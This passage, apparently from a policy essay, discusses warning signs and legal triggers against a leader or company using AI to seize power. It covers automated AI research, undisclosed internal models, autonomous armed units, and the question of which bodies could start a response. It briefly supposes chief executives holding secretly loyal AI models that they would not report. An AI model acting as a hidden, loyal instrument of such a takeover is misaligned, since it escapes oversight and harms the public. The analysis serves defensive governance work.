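The best evidence concerns the first sign, but it is mixed. According to IFP, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028. METR, which measures AI abilities, predicts in a simple forecast that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. On one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers given similar time improved it by 23%. But in August 2026, independent tests by the research organisation Epoch AI still showed no recent acceleration in AI progress overall. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from June 2026, comes close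 to creating a legal trigger, but it would only require companies to report any internal model that shows, unprompted, that it can substantially speed up AI research.

The second sign is harder to read from outside, because a large gap can also have an innocent cause. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and Winter and Bullock note that releasing such a model without warning could have done serious harm. A developer that restricts access for good reasons can therefore create the same gap that a plotter would want. A better trigger might be a large gap that lasts beyond a fixed period without outside supervision.

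For the third, Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, says that governments are rapidly adding AI to systems from administration to national defence. This trend doesn't show how many decisions still need a soldier's cooperation. A legislature could require the armed forces to report how many armed units can carry out an order with no human between the commander and the weapon. The count would cost little, and part of it could stay secret as long as legislators from several parties saw it.

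### What if the warning comes too late?

A staged plan fails if a seizure follows the warning too quickly. Even after a perfect warning, the heavy restriction might take effect too late, in which case the government pays for it and gains nothing. At a probability of 10%, a restriction that takes effect in time prevents 40 units more expected loss than the light package and costs 24 units more, so it is worth starting only if its chance of being in time is above 60%. With the imperfect warning sign described earlier, that chance must be above 81%.

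This is why preparation is valuable. If drafting the law and training inspectors in advance raised the chance of being in time from 50% to 90%, that preparation would be worth 3 units, assuming a perfect warning. This is the best argument for Winter and Bullock's approach, and it doesn't require unlimited spending.

Governments could also set triggers earlier. Suppose the share of armed units that need no human cooperation doubles every four months and becomes dangerous at 64%. A measure that takes one year to introduce needs a trigger at 8%, and a measure that takes two years needs one at 1%. But at 1%, a government would be reacting to a few experimental units, and most of its alarms might be false. Progress could also be less regular. IFP describes a worst case in which AI abilities jump every week or even every day.

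If no useful warning is possible, the staged plan shrinks to the light package. That doesn't justify adopting the heavy restriction today, because at an average probability of 2.8% it still costs more than it saves. The exception is a restriction that would cost much more later. Keeping autonomous units out of an army that has none might cost 5 units instead of 25, which would lower the threshold from 6% to 1%. Waiting would then be a mistake for anyone whose average is 2.8%. Supporters of waiting can answer that early rules often misjudge the technology, as the law on home taping did.

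### Who would pull the trigger?

A president planning to seize power won't order restrictions on their own army, and a chief executive with secretly loyal AI models won't report them. Winter and Bullock include White House oversight among their protections against overzealous regulators, but it doesn't help when the danger comes from the White House.

Reversing the default would help. A law could forbid fully autonomous armed units unless the legislature votes to permit them. A leader who blocked every vote would then leave the restriction in place. This approach is less flexible than a staged plan, but it suits measures that take little effort to adopt early.

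For other measures, several bodies could each have the power to act. Suppose there are three, and a plotter has an independent 30% chance of controlling each one. If all three must agree, the plotter can block the response by controlling any one of them, which has a 66% chance of happening. If any one body can start the response, the plotter must control all three, and the chance of that is only 2.7%. Letting any one body act also leads to more false alarms. If each body has a 5% chance of raising one, the chance that at least one does is 14%. The protection disappears if one president can appoint and dismiss the heads of all three.

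Someone independent must also be able to take the measurements. IFP would rely on companies to voluntarily disclose the gap between their internal and public models. That may be reasonable for tracking AI progress in general, but it is too weak as a trigger for action against a seizure of power, because the executives whom the trigger should restrain would decide whether to disclose the gap.
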